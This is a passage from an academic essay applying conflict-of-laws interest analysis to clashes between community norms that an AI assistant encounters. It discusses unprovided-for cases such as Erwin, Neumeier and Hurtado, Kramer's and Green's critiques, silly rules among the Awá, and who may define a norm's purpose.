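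The foundation is challenging the new laws. Economía Digital's *El Gobierno defiende al Thyssen* (2026) reported in July that Spain's government had filed papers supporting the museum's ownership. California's attorney general opposed the foundation's challenge, according to Economía Digital's *El fiscal opuesto a la fusión de Warner y Paramount* (2026). Libertad Digital's *El Thyssen, a punto de perder una de sus joyas* (2026) reports that two Jewish organisations in Spain have told the court that Spain has no legitimate interest in keeping the painting.

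Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial. On 19 October 2026 Judge John Walter, who had earlier ruled for the foundation, said he would decide from the written arguments and cancelled a hearing set for 26 October. By early December there was no report of a ruling.

The statutes show that a court's estimate of a state's loss can differ greatly from the state's own. The judges thought that California would lose little, and within nine months its legislature had reversed the result. But a legislature is hardly a neutral judge of that loss. Spain's parliament could pass a statute requiring its own courts to do the opposite, and the two states would then be in the same position as Texas and New York over abortion pills. Under Baxter's approach, each state gives up some cases in exchange for others, whereas California's statute covers the whole category. Currie wanted Congress to settle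 conflicts between American states. Congress has acted here, but Spain has no representatives in it.

### How much depends on place

Place of conduct does much of the work in these decisions.

| Case | Where the defendant acted | Main link to California | Law applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernhard* | Nevada | Crash there | California's |
| *Offshore Rental* | Louisiana | Employer based there | Louisiana's |
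| *Kearney*, future calls | Georgia | Clients on the line there | California's |
| *Kearney*, past calls | Georgia | Clients on the line there | Georgia's |
| *McCann* | Oklahoma | Victim moved there | Oklahoma's |
| *Cassirer* (2024) | Spain | Heir moved there | Spain's |

California's law lost whenever the state's only link to the case was that the plaintiff lived or did business there. The old territorial rules would often have given the same answers. Bernhard's injury happened in California and the officer's in Louisiana, and the traditional rule for movable property applies the law of the place where the object was when ownership passed. In *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation (9th Cir.)* (2024), Baylis observed that California's test had led to the same result as the federal test the courts had used before.

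The comparison makes a difference when conduct in one state has effects in another. In both *Bernhard* and *Kearney*, the defendants acted outside California and harmed people inside it, so a rule based on place alone would not distinguish the cases. Yet only Bernhard could claim damages. The brokers in *Kearney* had obeyed Georgia's law. The club in *Bernhard*, if Bernhard was right about the drinks, had broken Nevada's law, so it could not say it had relied on being allowed to serve drunk customers.

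Judges can make such comparisons without ranking values when they depend on fairly ordinary facts, such as whether people planned around one law or how much it would cost them to comply with another. Those facts don't settle the comparison when each state is firmly committed to its purpose and applying the other's law would defeat that purpose entirely in the case. Texas and New York would each concede few abortion cases, and *Cassirer* is nearly as hard. A judge who declares one state's loss greater in such a case is either weighing values or relying on location.

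An AI system advising people from different online communities has less to fall back on. The bereaved woman's post will appear in the medical forum, which is a kind of location, but its story comes from her group. *Kearney* is the useful precedent because the court noticed that a short announcement would satisfy California without breaking Georgia's rules. The assistant could likewise add sources for the general medical claims in her post and leave her account of the illness unchanged. If the forum also requires evidence for that account, the assistant still has to ask which community would lose more, and it may find no neutral answer.

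## Unprovided-for cases: when no law's purpose is at stake

In an unprovided-for case, neither state has an interest in having its rule applied. As Currie put it, "neither state cares what happens". Asking which state would lose more therefore makes no sense, because neither has anything to lose.

Unprovided-for cases arise when the plaintiff lives in a state whose law protects defendants and the defendant lives in a state whose law protects plaintiffs, so each state's rule could only benefit someone from the other state. One example is a Maine wife who guarantees a debt to a Massachusetts lender. Roosevelt adds that in accident cases, the accident generally has to happen in the plaintiff's state as well. If it happens in the defendant's state, that state may have its own reason to let an injured visitor recover. Currie suggested, for example, that the visitor could then pay the local hospital.

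### A Washington wife in an Oregon court

Thomas, who lived in Oregon, was driving a truck in Washington for an Oregon company when, according to the complaint, he carelessly injured a Washington man. The man's wife, Ruby Erwin, sued Thomas and the company in Oregon for loss of consortium, the loss of a spouse's companionship and support. An Oregon statute gave wives this claim, but Washington's courts still followed the common-law rule that a wife had none. The trial judge ruled against Erwin.

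In *Erwin v. Thomas*, Holman (1973) reversed that ruling for the Supreme Court of Oregon. He read Washington's rule as protecting defendants at the expense of wives. No Washington defendant would have to pay, so Washington had no reason to object if Oregon was more generous. He also thought it was "stretching the imagination more than a trifle" to suppose that Oregon's legislature had been concerned about every married woman in the nation whose husband was hurt outside Oregon. Neither state had a "vital interest", so the court applied Oregon law by default.

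Justice Bryson dissented. He wrote that the Oregon statute gave the claim to Oregon wives, and he did not see how Oregon's legislature could also give it to Washington wives. He objected that Erwin had no claim in Washington but acquired one by "merely stepping over the state boundary". Holman had no good answer, since he agreed that the legislature was not thinking of women like her.

Six years earlier, the same court had heard the reverse case, *Casey v. Manson Construction*. A Washington resident had injured an Oregon woman's husband in Washington, and the court applied Washington law and denied her claim. Together, the two decisions meant that a Washington wife could recover from an Oregon defendant, but an Oregon wife could not recover from a Washington defendant. The decisions are consistent, because only in *Casey* did Washington have a defendant to protect. Critics often accuse interest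 analysis of favouring local people, but here it left Oregonians worse off both as plaintiffs and as defendants.

### A passenger from Fort Erie

On 7 May 1969 Arthur Kuehner drove from his home in Buffalo, New York, to Fort Erie in Ontario, where he picked up a man named Neumeier, who lived there with his wife and children. While they were driving elsewhere in Ontario, a train hit the car at a level crossing and killed both men. Neumeier's widow sued Kuehner's estate and the railway company in New York. Ontario had softened its guest statute since *Babcock* to make a host liable to a passenger, but only for gross negligence. In New York, ordinary negligence was enough.

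In *Babcock*, Fuld had taken the statute to protect Ontario's insurers from fraud. In *Neumeier v. Kuehner*, the host and his insurance came from New York and the guest came from Ontario, so on that reading neither place had an interest. Fuld (1972) conceded that the purpose might instead be to protect drivers from "ungrateful guests", which would give Ontario an interest only if the statute was meant to protect visiting drivers too. He did not decide whether it was, and wrote only that the statute plainly concerned, at a minimum, Ontario residents riding in cars on Ontario's roads. But those residents are the people the statute burdens, and a state's interest depends on the people its law is meant to help.

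He relied instead on three rules for guests' claims, which he had first proposed in 1969:

1. If host and guest live in the same state and the car is registered there, that state's law governs.
2. A host who drives in his own state can rely on its protection, and a guest injured in her own state can rely on its right to recover.
3. In other cases where they live in different states, the law of the place of the accident normally governs. A court may depart from it if doing so would serve the laws' purposes without disrupting relations between states or creating great uncertainty.

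Neumeier was injured at home, but his home law did not let him recover for ordinary negligence, so the third rule covered the case. The court applied Ontario's law, and the widow had to prove gross negligence. Fuld saw no New York purpose that applying New York's law would serve, and he quoted Willis Reese, who had asked whether New York's rule was "really intended to be manna for the entire world". Applying it would also have exposed New Yorkers to more liability on Ontario's roads than Ontario's own drivers faced, and encouraged people to sue in New York for money they could not get at home.

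Both courts doubted that their own state's rule was meant for nonresident plaintiffs, but Oregon applied its rule anyway and New York did not. Fuld's solution makes results easier to predict and gives plaintiffs less reason to forum-shop, but the result in *Neumeier* depends on where the train hit the car, much as it would have under the territorial method.

### A third purpose in *Hurtado*

The Mexican family in *Hurtado* lived in the state of Zacatecas. In January 1969, Antonio Hurtado was visiting California and riding in his cousin Manuel's car in Sacramento County. He died when the car hit a truck parked partly on the road. His widow and children sued Manuel and the truck's owner, both Californians. Mexican law limited damages to $1,946.72.

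If these laws only concern who bears the loss, the case is unprovided for, because Mexico's limit protects Mexican defendants and California's full damages compensate Californian families. Sullivan (1974) accepted both points in *Hurtado v. Superior Court*. Strictly, his decision depended only on Mexico's lack of interest, because he held that a California court then applies California law, as Holman had done in Oregon.

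Sullivan went on to identify a California interest anyway, because he thought lawyers were misreading *Reich*. He separated three aspects of a wrongful death claim. Compensation concerns local survivors, and a limit on damages concerns local defendants, but deterrence, which unlimited damages strengthen, concerns everyone in the state. Once deterrence is considered, the case is a false conflict in which only California has an interest.

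California's interest in deterrence made no difference to the result in Sacramento, but it could have if the family had sued in Mexico. A judge there who saw an unprovided-for case and applied forum law would have awarded them less than $2,000, while one who recognised California's interest would have awarded full damages.

Manuel Hurtado also argued that nobody should recover more abroad than at home. Sullivan disagreed, quoting the conflicts scholar David Cavers, who wrote that a limit on damages does not express a preference that "widows and orphans should be denied full recovery". Similarly, Ontario may have wanted its guest statute to protect Ontario hosts, without caring whether a New York host's insurer paid an Ontario widow.

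### Forum law, shared policies and equal treatment

Currie's usual solution was to apply the forum's law. In the passage Holman quotes, he called this "the more convenient disposition", and he gave a fuller reason elsewhere, in a passage Kramer reproduces. When no state's policy is at stake, Currie wrote, the only remaining concern is justice between the parties. He thought the court should look for it in its own law, a body of experience that has served well in deciding local disputes, and that dismissing the case instead would be "harsh". In a true conflict, his reason for applying forum law was instead the court's duty to its own state's policy.

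Kramer asks why it is harsh to dismiss a claim when the plaintiff cannot point to any law that supports it. He also notes that Currie would have been equally content with forum law that barred the claim. This is awkward in Ruby Erwin's case because Oregon's accumulated experience favoured her and Washington's did not, so what counted as justice between her and Thomas depended on where she sued.

Currie also thought that judges could look for a policy the two states share. This works fairly well in *Neumeier*. Ontario and New York both generally make careless drivers pay the people they injure, and if Ontario's exception protects only Ontario hosts, the shared policy favours the widow in either court. It is less useful in *Erwin*, where Washington and Oregon agreed that a careless driver should pay for the harm he causes but disagreed about whether that harm included a wife's loss. A judge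 can include or exclude her by describing the shared policy more broadly or more narrowly.

Later, Currie considered whether the constitutional clauses that limit discrimination against outsiders might require a court in such a case to give a non-resident the benefit of the law of the court's own state. A court that withholds its law from an outsider can often justify this by saying that another state's interest would otherwise suffer, but it cannot do so in an unprovided-for case, because no other state has a competing interest. *Questions on the Privileges and Immunities Clause and Interest Analysis*, a set of course questions, includes a question about the problem these cases create for Currie's claim that his method is compatible with the clause. The main problem seems to be this lack of a competing interest.

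Judge Bergan argued for equal treatment in his *Neumeier* dissent. If a second passenger, from Buffalo, had died in Kuehner's car, New York would have let that passenger's family recover for ordinary negligence, but not Neumeier's. Bergan thought it improper for a court to decide a man's rights by "where he happens to live". Fuld answered that the difference came from the different laws of places with real connections to the case, and was not invidious discrimination. That answer is good only if Ontario wanted its own guest passengers to go without compensation. The privileges and immunities clause would not have helped Neumeier's widow, because it protects citizens of other American states and she was Canadian.

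### Does the category exist?

In another article, published in 1989, Kramer called the unprovided-for case a myth. As Roosevelt summarises it, Kramer's reasoning is the same as for *Walton*: if no law gives the plaintiff a right to recover, the plaintiff loses and nothing is left unprovided for.

Kramer also distinguishes a law that gives a right from a law that gives a defence against it. *Questions on (so-called) unprovided-for cases* applies this distinction to *Neumeier*. On Kramer's view, Ontario has an interest in applying its ordinary negligence law, which gives Neumeier's widow a claim, but no reason to offer a New Yorker the defence in its guest statute, so she wins under Ontario law. Ruby Erwin loses, because Washington never gave wives a claim and Oregon's statute was not meant for her.

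A legislature can often achieve the same result by giving hosts a defence unless they were grossly negligent, or by giving guests a claim only if their host was grossly negligent. Ontario's drafters probably did not think that their choice of wording would decide whether a New York host had to pay. Roosevelt accepts that the line between the two can be hard to draw, though he thinks it is sometimes easy.

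Kramer then changed his results to comply with the privileges and immunities clause. One of his examples is a variant of *Grant v. McAuliffe* in which the injured person is an Arizonan. At first Kramer let the plaintiff win, because Arizona had no reason to let a Californian's estate use its rule that a claim ends when the driver at fault dies. But under the clause Arizona cannot deny outsiders a defence that it gives its own people, so the plaintiff now loses. Likewise, Oregon cannot refuse Ruby Erwin a claim that it would give an Oregon wife, so she now wins, although Kramer originally had her lose.

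Roosevelt thinks Kramer should have gone further. By the same reasoning, Washington has to protect Thomas from such claims as it protects local drivers. Oregon law then gives Erwin a right, Washington law gives Thomas a defence, and the case is a true conflict. Each state needs a rule about which law should prevail, and the rule may not depend on which party is local. Oregon could, for example, give priority to the law of the place of the accident, and Erwin would lose.

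| Approach to *Erwin* | Wife sues in Oregon | Wife sues in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Forum law by default (Currie) | Wins | Loses |
| Purposes alone (Kramer) | Loses | Loses |
| Purposes and equal treatment (Kramer) | Wins | Loses |
| Equal treatment, with priority for the place of the accident (Roosevelt) | Loses | Loses |

Once Kramer takes equality into account, he reaches the same results as Currie in these two courts. Roosevelt complains that the plaintiff would then win only by suing in the defendant's home state. Roosevelt's own approach can avoid this, but only by creating a conflict between rights that serve neither state's original purpose. It also depends on a constitution that binds both states, and two online communities have no such constitution.

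Kramer's argument was so well received that scholars largely stopped discussing the problem. Green (2017), in *The Return of the Unprovided-For Case*, replied that "the myth is a myth". In his view, Kramer shows only that a judge can always find policies that would justify some law to fill the gap. Such policies are reasons for having a law, not laws themselves, so a judge who acts on them is making law. In *Neumeier*, for example, Ontario had never enacted a negligence law that exempted guests of New York hosts from its guest statute. A judge who applied one would be making a rule that Ontario might sensibly have adopted.

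Green thinks this is fatal to interest analysis as a whole. If judges have to consult such freestanding policies when there is a gap, they have to consult them in every choice-of-law case, because the policies are relevant there too, and that leaves no clear method.

His point about making law is persuasive, and it counts heavily against Currie's claim that judges are only interpreting. It is a weaker objection to someone who accepts that judges are filling gaps and defends interest analysis because it applies a rule only where the rule does some good. But that defence doesn't help in an unprovided-for case, where neither rule would do any good.

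### Permission, or a missed purpose?

When neither state's rule on a disputed issue has a purpose to serve, the rest of both states' laws still applies, including everything on which they agree. In all three of these cases, the defendant could therefore still be in the wrong, because careless driving was wrong in Washington, Ontario and California. The states disagreed only about a further issue, such as whether Ruby Erwin could claim as well as her husband. Thomas might still have had to compensate her husband.

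The analyst may also have missed a purpose, as the *Hurtado* court would have if it had considered only compensation. Holman's reading of Washington's rule is open to the same doubt, and *Questions on (so-called) unprovided-for cases* asks whether Washington really denied wives this claim to protect defendants. Any rule that denies a claim benefits defendants, so a judge can always say its purpose was to protect them, whatever the real reason.

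Washington's rule may instead have been part of its law of marriage. In *Berghammer v. Smith* (1971), which Bryson quoted, the Supreme Court of Iowa treated a wife's claim for loss of consortium as a question about the rights of spouses, which concerned only the state where the couple lived. On that reading, only Washington had an interest in *Erwin*, so the conflict was false and Ruby Erwin should have lost. Holman rejected the Iowa court's approach but did not consider whether Washington's judges might have shared its view of marriage. A judge who finds no interest on either side therefore has good reason to recheck the purposes of both laws before turning to forum law or any other default.

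The same caution applies to community norms. Suppose a member of the medical forum asks an AI assistant to shorten his note on pain relief so he can post it to the bereavement group. The group's norm protects grieving people who describe what happened to them, and he is not doing that. The forum's norm protects the forum's readers, who won't see the note. If the note gives a dangerous dose, neither norm's purpose seems to require the assistant to point out the error. But some of the group's members may be caring for another sick relative, and both communities would surely want the dose corrected.

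## Whether community norms have purposes that can settle their reach

Legal scholars have already tried to apply choice-of-law techniques to clashes that don't involve two states. The attempt closest to interest analysis is *From Multiculturalism to Technique*, by Knop, Michaels and Riles (2012). They address a deadlock among feminists over practices such as veiling and polygamy, where the choice seemed to be between women's equality and respect for another culture. They suggest approaching such a clash as a lawyer approaches a dispute between two states, by asking a series of narrow questions about one issue and the people in one case. They assume that this can work, at least in theory, for "any normative communities", although their worked example concerns the laws of two states.

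### A father's gift

Toru lives in Japan, where he founded a health-food company. He gave his daughter Yoshiko, who lives in California, all the shares in its Californian subsidiary, and the transfer was documented as a gift. A year later she signed a proxy that let him vote the shares for eleven months, and he went on making the important decisions for years after it lapsed. Then the subsidiary lost a customer that had provided three-quarters of its business, and the two disagreed about how to save it. Toru asked a Californian court to declare that he still owned the subsidiary, saying he had given her the shares "in name only", to settle the succession before he died. The details are invented, but the case was inspired by a real Californian lawsuit in which Riles was an expert witness.

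Under Californian law, a gift fails unless the giver gives up control completely, while Japanese law has no such requirement. Knop and colleagues interpret California's rule as protecting givers against trickery, and Japan's as protecting receivers who have relied on a promise. In the case they discuss, the giver lives in Japan and the receiver in California, so neither state has much interest in applying its own rule. Knop and colleagues conclude that "an actual conflict does not exist".

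In a footnote they add that such a case is technically unprovided for. The court still has to decide who owns the company. If each court falls back on its own law, as Currie suggested, Toru wins in California, where his continued control defeats the gift, and Yoshiko wins in Japan.

The result also depends on treating the dispute as one about gifts. A court could equally treat it as a matter of company law, and father and daughter would then swap the laws they rely on. Toru would rely on Japanese law, because courts there have let the heads of family companies keep control of shares that others hold in name only. Yoshiko would rely on Californian law, under which the right to vote comes with the shares unless the parties formally agree otherwise. Knop and colleagues don't repeat the interest analysis for company law, but California's rule seems partly meant to protect outsiders who deal with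 its companies, such as the investment bank that wants to know what Yoshiko's shares entitle her to. Japan's practice helps a family business survive its founder. Both purposes are at stake, so the case is a true conflict under company law, although it was unprovided-for when treated as a gift.

Knop and colleagues acknowledge this freedom, calling the claims about purpose "something of a sleight of hand", neither necessarily true nor necessarily false, and impossible to refute. They defend them as useful fictions, like the mathematician's line without width. By acting as if the claims were true, a court can settle the case without deciding which culture has the better view of gifts.

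That defence suits a court, which has to end the dispute and has the authority to do so. It suits an AI assistant less well, because a group's members can read what the assistant says their norm is for and object that it is wrong. The assistant should treat a statement about a norm's purpose as a factual claim that needs evidence.

### Rules without a state

Michaels, one of the three, later argued in *Global Legal Pluralism and Conflict of Laws* for extending conflict of laws to non-state law, such as religious or customary rules. He surveys several proposals. Paul Schiff Berman wants courts to defer more readily to the norms of non-state groups, but offers no concrete rules. Gunther Teubner, who writes about clashes between international legal regimes, would link a dispute to a regime by function rather than by place, and would have the decision-maker create a new rule instead of choosing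 between the existing ones. Dirk Pulkowski would apply the rules of whichever regime would be harmed more if its rules were not applied, as Baxter proposed for American states. Linking disputes to regimes by function, as Teubner suggests, would be useful for online communities, which have no territory.

Michaels sees two difficulties with non-state rules. The rules are often less comprehensive than a state's law, so a judge may find that the community has no rule on some point. And a community without institutions often has no clear answer to a legal question until its members have discussed it, so even a very well-informed outsider could not find one before then.

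He also stresses that courts applying conflict of laws never claim a neutral standpoint. If a French court recognises a rule of Palestinian law, it decides only what effect that rule has in French law. An assistant could limit its conclusions in the same way. If it concludes that a group's norm doesn't cover a request, that settles only how the assistant responds, and the group remains free to read its norm differently.

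### A patchwork of communities

The question has become practical because some AI researchers want AI systems to follow the norms of many different communities. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the assumption that people with enough time and information would agree about values. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which communities with lasting disagreements live together through conventions, courts and habits of compromise. On this view, an AI system should behave as its current setting requires, rather than aim at a single set of human values.

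A request that touches two communities then causes trouble. Leibo and colleagues rely on institutions and negotiation to manage such disagreements, but an assistant can't take a dispute to an institution while a user waits for an answer. A quick way to recognise false conflicts would help it a great deal.

The same essay also gives reasons to doubt that a community norm has a purpose that can settle its reach. It suggests that people usually cannot tell which of their own rules are critical for cooperation and which are arbitrary, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. It also points out that communities often direct their norms at outsiders, as when environmental groups lobby for rules that bind everyone.

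### Four premises

Interest analysis can sort clashes between norms only if four things are true:

1. The norm has a purpose.
2. An outsider can identify the purpose.
3. The purpose limits the norm's reach.
4. The community would accept that limit.

Critics doubted some of these even for statutes, and informal norms rarely come with the debates and judgments that courts use as evidence. Still, all four are plausible for many norms. The medical forum probably asks for sources so that its readers don't act on bad information. An outsider can guess this, and the forum's written rules may well confirm it. This purpose applies only if the forum's readers will see the claim, and few members would mind if someone left the sources out of a letter to her sister. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives a simpler example, a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" that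 may no longer apply once the emergency is over.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that AI systems need the reasons behind values and norms to apply them in new situations. They criticise systems that store values as rankings or as plain text. A ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not that the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about people's safety. One of their examples is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. The wording of a ban on slurs covers those posts, but its likely purpose of protecting minorities from contempt does not. They acknowledge that the richer models they propose are still mostly theoretical.

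An assistant would do better if it knew a community's reasons for its norms. But some communities may have no reasons to give, and others have reasons that don't limit a norm's reach.

### Arbitrary norms

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if a person's following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does. By this definition, a speed limit is important and a dress code is silly, even if the dress code means a great deal to the people who follow it.

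Their main example comes from ethnographers' study of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and then keep it warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips but used only nine of the arrows, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that copied only what makes an arrow work would drop many of these practices and so break the group's rules. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

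Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to show why a group might benefit from such rules. Each simulated group has 100 members. Some always punish rule-breakers and the others never do, but nobody knows how many punishers there are. In each round, members meet in pairs, and one of each pair is randomly made the potential victim and the other a bystander. Each pair meets an outsider, who obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if the outsider breaks it, but a silly rule doesn't affect the victim either way. Punishers lose a small amount each round by signaling that they will punish. Members learn from every encounter, and anyone who no longer thinks membership is worthwhile leaves permanently.

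If we ignore the signalling cost, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Silly rules help members find out whether they are, because these rules add encounters without replacing any important ones. When nine encounters in ten concern silly rules, a member sees about ten bystanders for every one whose behaviour affects her own payoff.

This matters most when members are unsure. A member estimates the share of punishers as *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers she has seen, each including a starting count for her earlier experience. Starting counts of 30 and 20 give an estimate of 60%, and seeing one non-punisher lowers it only to 59%. Starting counts of 1.2 and 0.8 also give 60%, but seeing one non-punisher lowers it to 40%, and she may well leave a group that was worth staying in.

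The researchers ran 1,000 groups at each setting. When members were confident, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them shrank and collapsed more often. The researchers then weakened members' confidence while keeping the true share of punishers at 60%. If signalling was only a small burden, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of encounters concerned silly rules survived, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and the survivors first lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, so that leaving was the sensible choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to simulated agents that learn whether to enforce and obey rules.

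If a rule's purpose has to be a benefit that comes from that particular rule, the Awá rule about dark feathers has no purpose. The Awá then never have an interest in applying it, and any norm with an ordinary purpose defeats it. A clash between two arbitrary norms is always an unprovided-for case. An assistant that reasoned this way would systematically override norms that may help hold a community together.

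Based on the model, another possible purpose of the rule is to let members see whether people still enforce the group's rules. That purpose limits the rule's reach to breaches that members can observe. The Awá learn nothing about one another when someone in another country makes a bright-feathered arrow for a museum, but they do when a robot makes one in the village, even though the robot isn't Awá. As in the model, the rule-breaker is an outsider, and members learn about the bystanders.

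This limit is workable, but the Awá might not accept it. The simulations show that arbitrary rules that take little effort to follow can help a group, but they don't show that the Awá keep their rules for that reason. According to the ethnographers, the Awá associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors, and fire with masculinity and divinity. Someone who believes this may think a bright-feathered arrow is wrong even where no Awá will see it.

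The number of breaches also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise that an AI system that cannot follow every rule should compromise on silly rules first. This is sensible in a single case, where a breach does the group little harm. But they also ask whether large numbers of artificial agents that ignore silly rules would deprive people of the information those rules provide. A popular assistant makes the same choice in many conversations, so it should consider the whole category of cases, as Baxter asked judges to do.

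It is also hard to tell which norms are arbitrary. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, note that groups often leave their norms partly unstated and enforce them through silence or exclusion, without explaining what someone did wrong. In their experiments, AI agents copied individual members' habits along with the rules the group enforced.

### Norms of membership and respect

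Some norms show who belongs to a group. The ethnographers described the Awá man's strange arrows as another sign of "his loss of 'Awá-ness'". Such a norm usually applies only to members, which suits interest analysis well. Suppose people in the bereavement group end their posts with the date of their loss. An assistant helping a researcher write to the group shouldn't add a date, because it would falsely present the researcher as bereaved. The group would surely agree, even if its written rule requires every post to end with one.

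It is less clear what to do when people disagree about who a community's members are. Currie could use the law of domicile to assign a married woman to Massachusetts. But people belong to many communities at once, often without formal admission, and no comparable law determines which community counts. If the disputed norm is itself a rule about membership, an analyst who limits it to the community's "own people" has already assumed an answer to the dispute.

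A norm that binds only a community's members can still clash with what others expect. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. If the norm's purpose is to keep believers from taking part in ceremonies that their faith rejects, that purpose is at stake whenever a customer asks a believer to help with one. The couple may belong to a community that expects shops to serve everyone equally, and the purpose of that norm is at stake too. Limiting each norm to its own community's members doesn't remove the conflict, because the sale involves members of both.

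The purpose of a norm of respect tends to restate the norm. Visitors take off their shoes in a temple to show respect. That purpose is at stake whenever keeping one's shoes on would be disrespectful, which is what the analyst was trying to find out. Suppose a game designer asks an assistant whether the characters in a scene set in a temple should be barefoot. Knowing that the norm is about respect doesn't settle the question, so the designer has to ask people who worship there.

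### Norms meant for everyone

A ban on cruelty to animals exists to prevent suffering, and an animal suffers wherever it lives and whoever hurts it. If a member of a hunting forum asks an assistant how to set a trap, an animal-rights group that considers trapping cruel has an interest in the answer, even if none of its members ever see the conversation. Applied strictly, interest analysis therefore finds a true conflict in almost every conversation about hunting, farming or leather, much as it does for abortion laws. It no longer distinguishes the communities that a request affects from those that merely disapprove of it.

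A ban on blasphemy may be meant to protect believers from insult or to prevent an offence against God. On the first reading, it applies only to what believers are likely to see or hear, so it does not cover a novelist's private draft. The second reading extends it to the draft, because God would know of the draft even if it were never published. Secular people may find the first reading more natural, and it eliminates far more clashes, but many believers would reject it.

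An assistant can still limit such norms by some principle other than purpose. It could presume that a community's norms govern only the community's own spaces and its members' dealings with one another, unless the community claims more. American courts apply similar presumptions to statutes. The presumption also fairly reflects the view of many believers, who think blasphemy is wrong everywhere but don't expect everyone else's software to prevent it. However, Michaels warns that some matters go unregulated when every legal system holds back to avoid conflict. If the presumption limits the animal-rights group's norm to the group, and the hunters have no norm about traps, then neither community's norms protect the animal.

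Courts also have a public policy exception, which lets a judge refuse to apply a foreign law that violates the forum's core values. Knop and colleagues value the exception coming last, after narrower steps have often made it unnecessary. An AI developer's prohibitions, for instance on helping anyone torture an animal, could work the same way. They would give the trapped animal some protection, but would reflect the developer's values rather than either community's.

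### Who can say what a norm is for?

Members may disagree about a norm's purpose, and the result then depends on whom the analyst believes. Knop and colleagues discuss *Lovelace v. Canada*, which the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 1981. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, lost her legal status as an Indian when she married a non-Indian man. A Maliseet man who married a non-Indian woman would have kept his status. The Canadian government argued that this rule, part of its Indian Act, reflected indigenous tradition. Lovelace replied that the Maliseet had historically traced descent through women, and that Maliseet men had come to mistake the Act's rule for their own custom.

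The Maliseet had an interest in the rule if, as the government claimed, it preserved their tradition. If Lovelace was right that its purpose came from colonial officials, the community probably had no interest in it. An outsider who asked only the men might never have heard her account.

The legal scholar Madhavi Sunder recommends that courts treat a community's elites and dissenters equally, and then reject accounts of its culture that discriminate. Knop and colleagues also see value in letting dissenters describe their community's norms, but they hold that a judge may adopt the more progressive account only if it is also the best assessment of the law as it is. They cite the anthropologist Saba Mahmood's work on pious women in Egypt to point out that women will not necessarily offer the more egalitarian account.

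An assistant should probably follow the judge's rule, since it would otherwise replace the community's norm with one it prefers. The rule does favour whoever has had the power to enforce a norm, because past enforcement is the best evidence of what the norm is now. When the members' dispute affects the answer, the assistant can at least tell the user about it.

Other communities have never stated a purpose for their norms, and their members just know how they do things. If only a discussion among the members could settle what a norm is for, an assistant that supplies a purpose is making the norm rather than interpreting it. Green made the same objection to judges who fill gaps with policies no legislature has enacted.

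Courts face a milder version of this problem when they have to establish foreign law. In common-law countries, the parties usually call expert witnesses, who often disagree. A well-known German case produced seven competing opinions. A mistake does limited harm, because a Californian judge's view of Japanese law sets no precedent in Japan. An assistant's mistakes could spread further. If it tells thousands of newcomers what a group's norm is for, they may bring that version into the group, and members may in time take it for their own, as Lovelace said Maliseet men had done with the Act.

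### When an outsider describes a purpose too narrowly

An outsider can make almost any clash disappear by describing one side's purpose narrowly enough. In the case of the bereaved woman's post for the medical forum, at least two descriptions of why her group forbids challenges fit everything the group does. If the rule exists only so that people can talk freely in the group, the conflict is false. If it is meant to assure members that nobody who helps them with their stories will ever cross-examine them, the conflict is true, because the assistant puts that purpose at stake when it starts asking for evidence.

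An assistant has a motive to read a community's norm narrowly, because its user wants the task done. Judges can be tempted too, but in court each side has a lawyer to argue for the reading that helps it. A community whose norm comes up in a private conversation usually has nobody there to speak for it.

The most direct safeguard is to ask members. Asking about cases is likely to work better than asking about purposes, since people who can't explain a norm can often say whether a particular act would break it. An assistant's developer could put a range of cases to many members in advance, including some who have quarrelled with the moderators. Their answers would show how far the norm reaches, and the developer would need to consider its purpose only for cases nobody had thought to ask about. This takes time, and a small or private group may not want to answer.

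A community's own rulings can also indicate how far a norm reaches. If the bereavement group's moderators have let members publish edited versions of their stories elsewhere, the norm probably applies only within the group, but if they have expelled someone for doing so, it probably applies outside the group too. Such rulings are harder to reinterpret to suit a preferred answer than a statement of purpose is, because the moderators made them before anyone wanted a particular answer from the assistant. But moderators often remove posts without giving a reason, and their rulings may reflect only their own views.

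When doubt remains, the assistant can treat the conflict as true, as a judge would under the stricter test for false conflicts. Wrongly finding a false conflict is the more serious error, because the assistant then overrides a community's norm without anyone noticing. If it wrongly finds a true conflict, it puts some effort into looking for an answer that suits both communities, or tells the user about a problem that doesn't exist.

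The assistant can count only purposes that members have expressed or that the community's rulings support. Otherwise, it would find a second interest in every clash when it applies this test. Even with this limit, most clashes that involve norms of respect, or norms meant for everyone, will remain true conflicts.

In the bereaved woman's case, the assistant can start by asking her whether members of the group would mind an assistant asking her for sources. She belongs to the group and may know. Her answer is not impartial, because she also wants the post written, but the account of the illness is hers, and she is one of the people the norm protects.

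## Four interactions sorted step by step

Invented cases are a good test of the method because we can set every fact and then change just one. In the four cases below, the people, their requests and all the communities except the religions are invented. In each case, the assistant follows Currie's steps, with communities in place of states.

### Recording a call

Dana asks an AI meeting assistant to record her video call with Sam. Community X allows a recording only if every speaker consents. Community Y requires consent from only one person on the call, who can be the person recording, so the norms differ on whether Dana needs Sam's consent. Suppose X's members say their norm protects X's speakers, who want to control where their words go, and Y's members say theirs protects Y's record-keepers, who want proof of what people have promised them.

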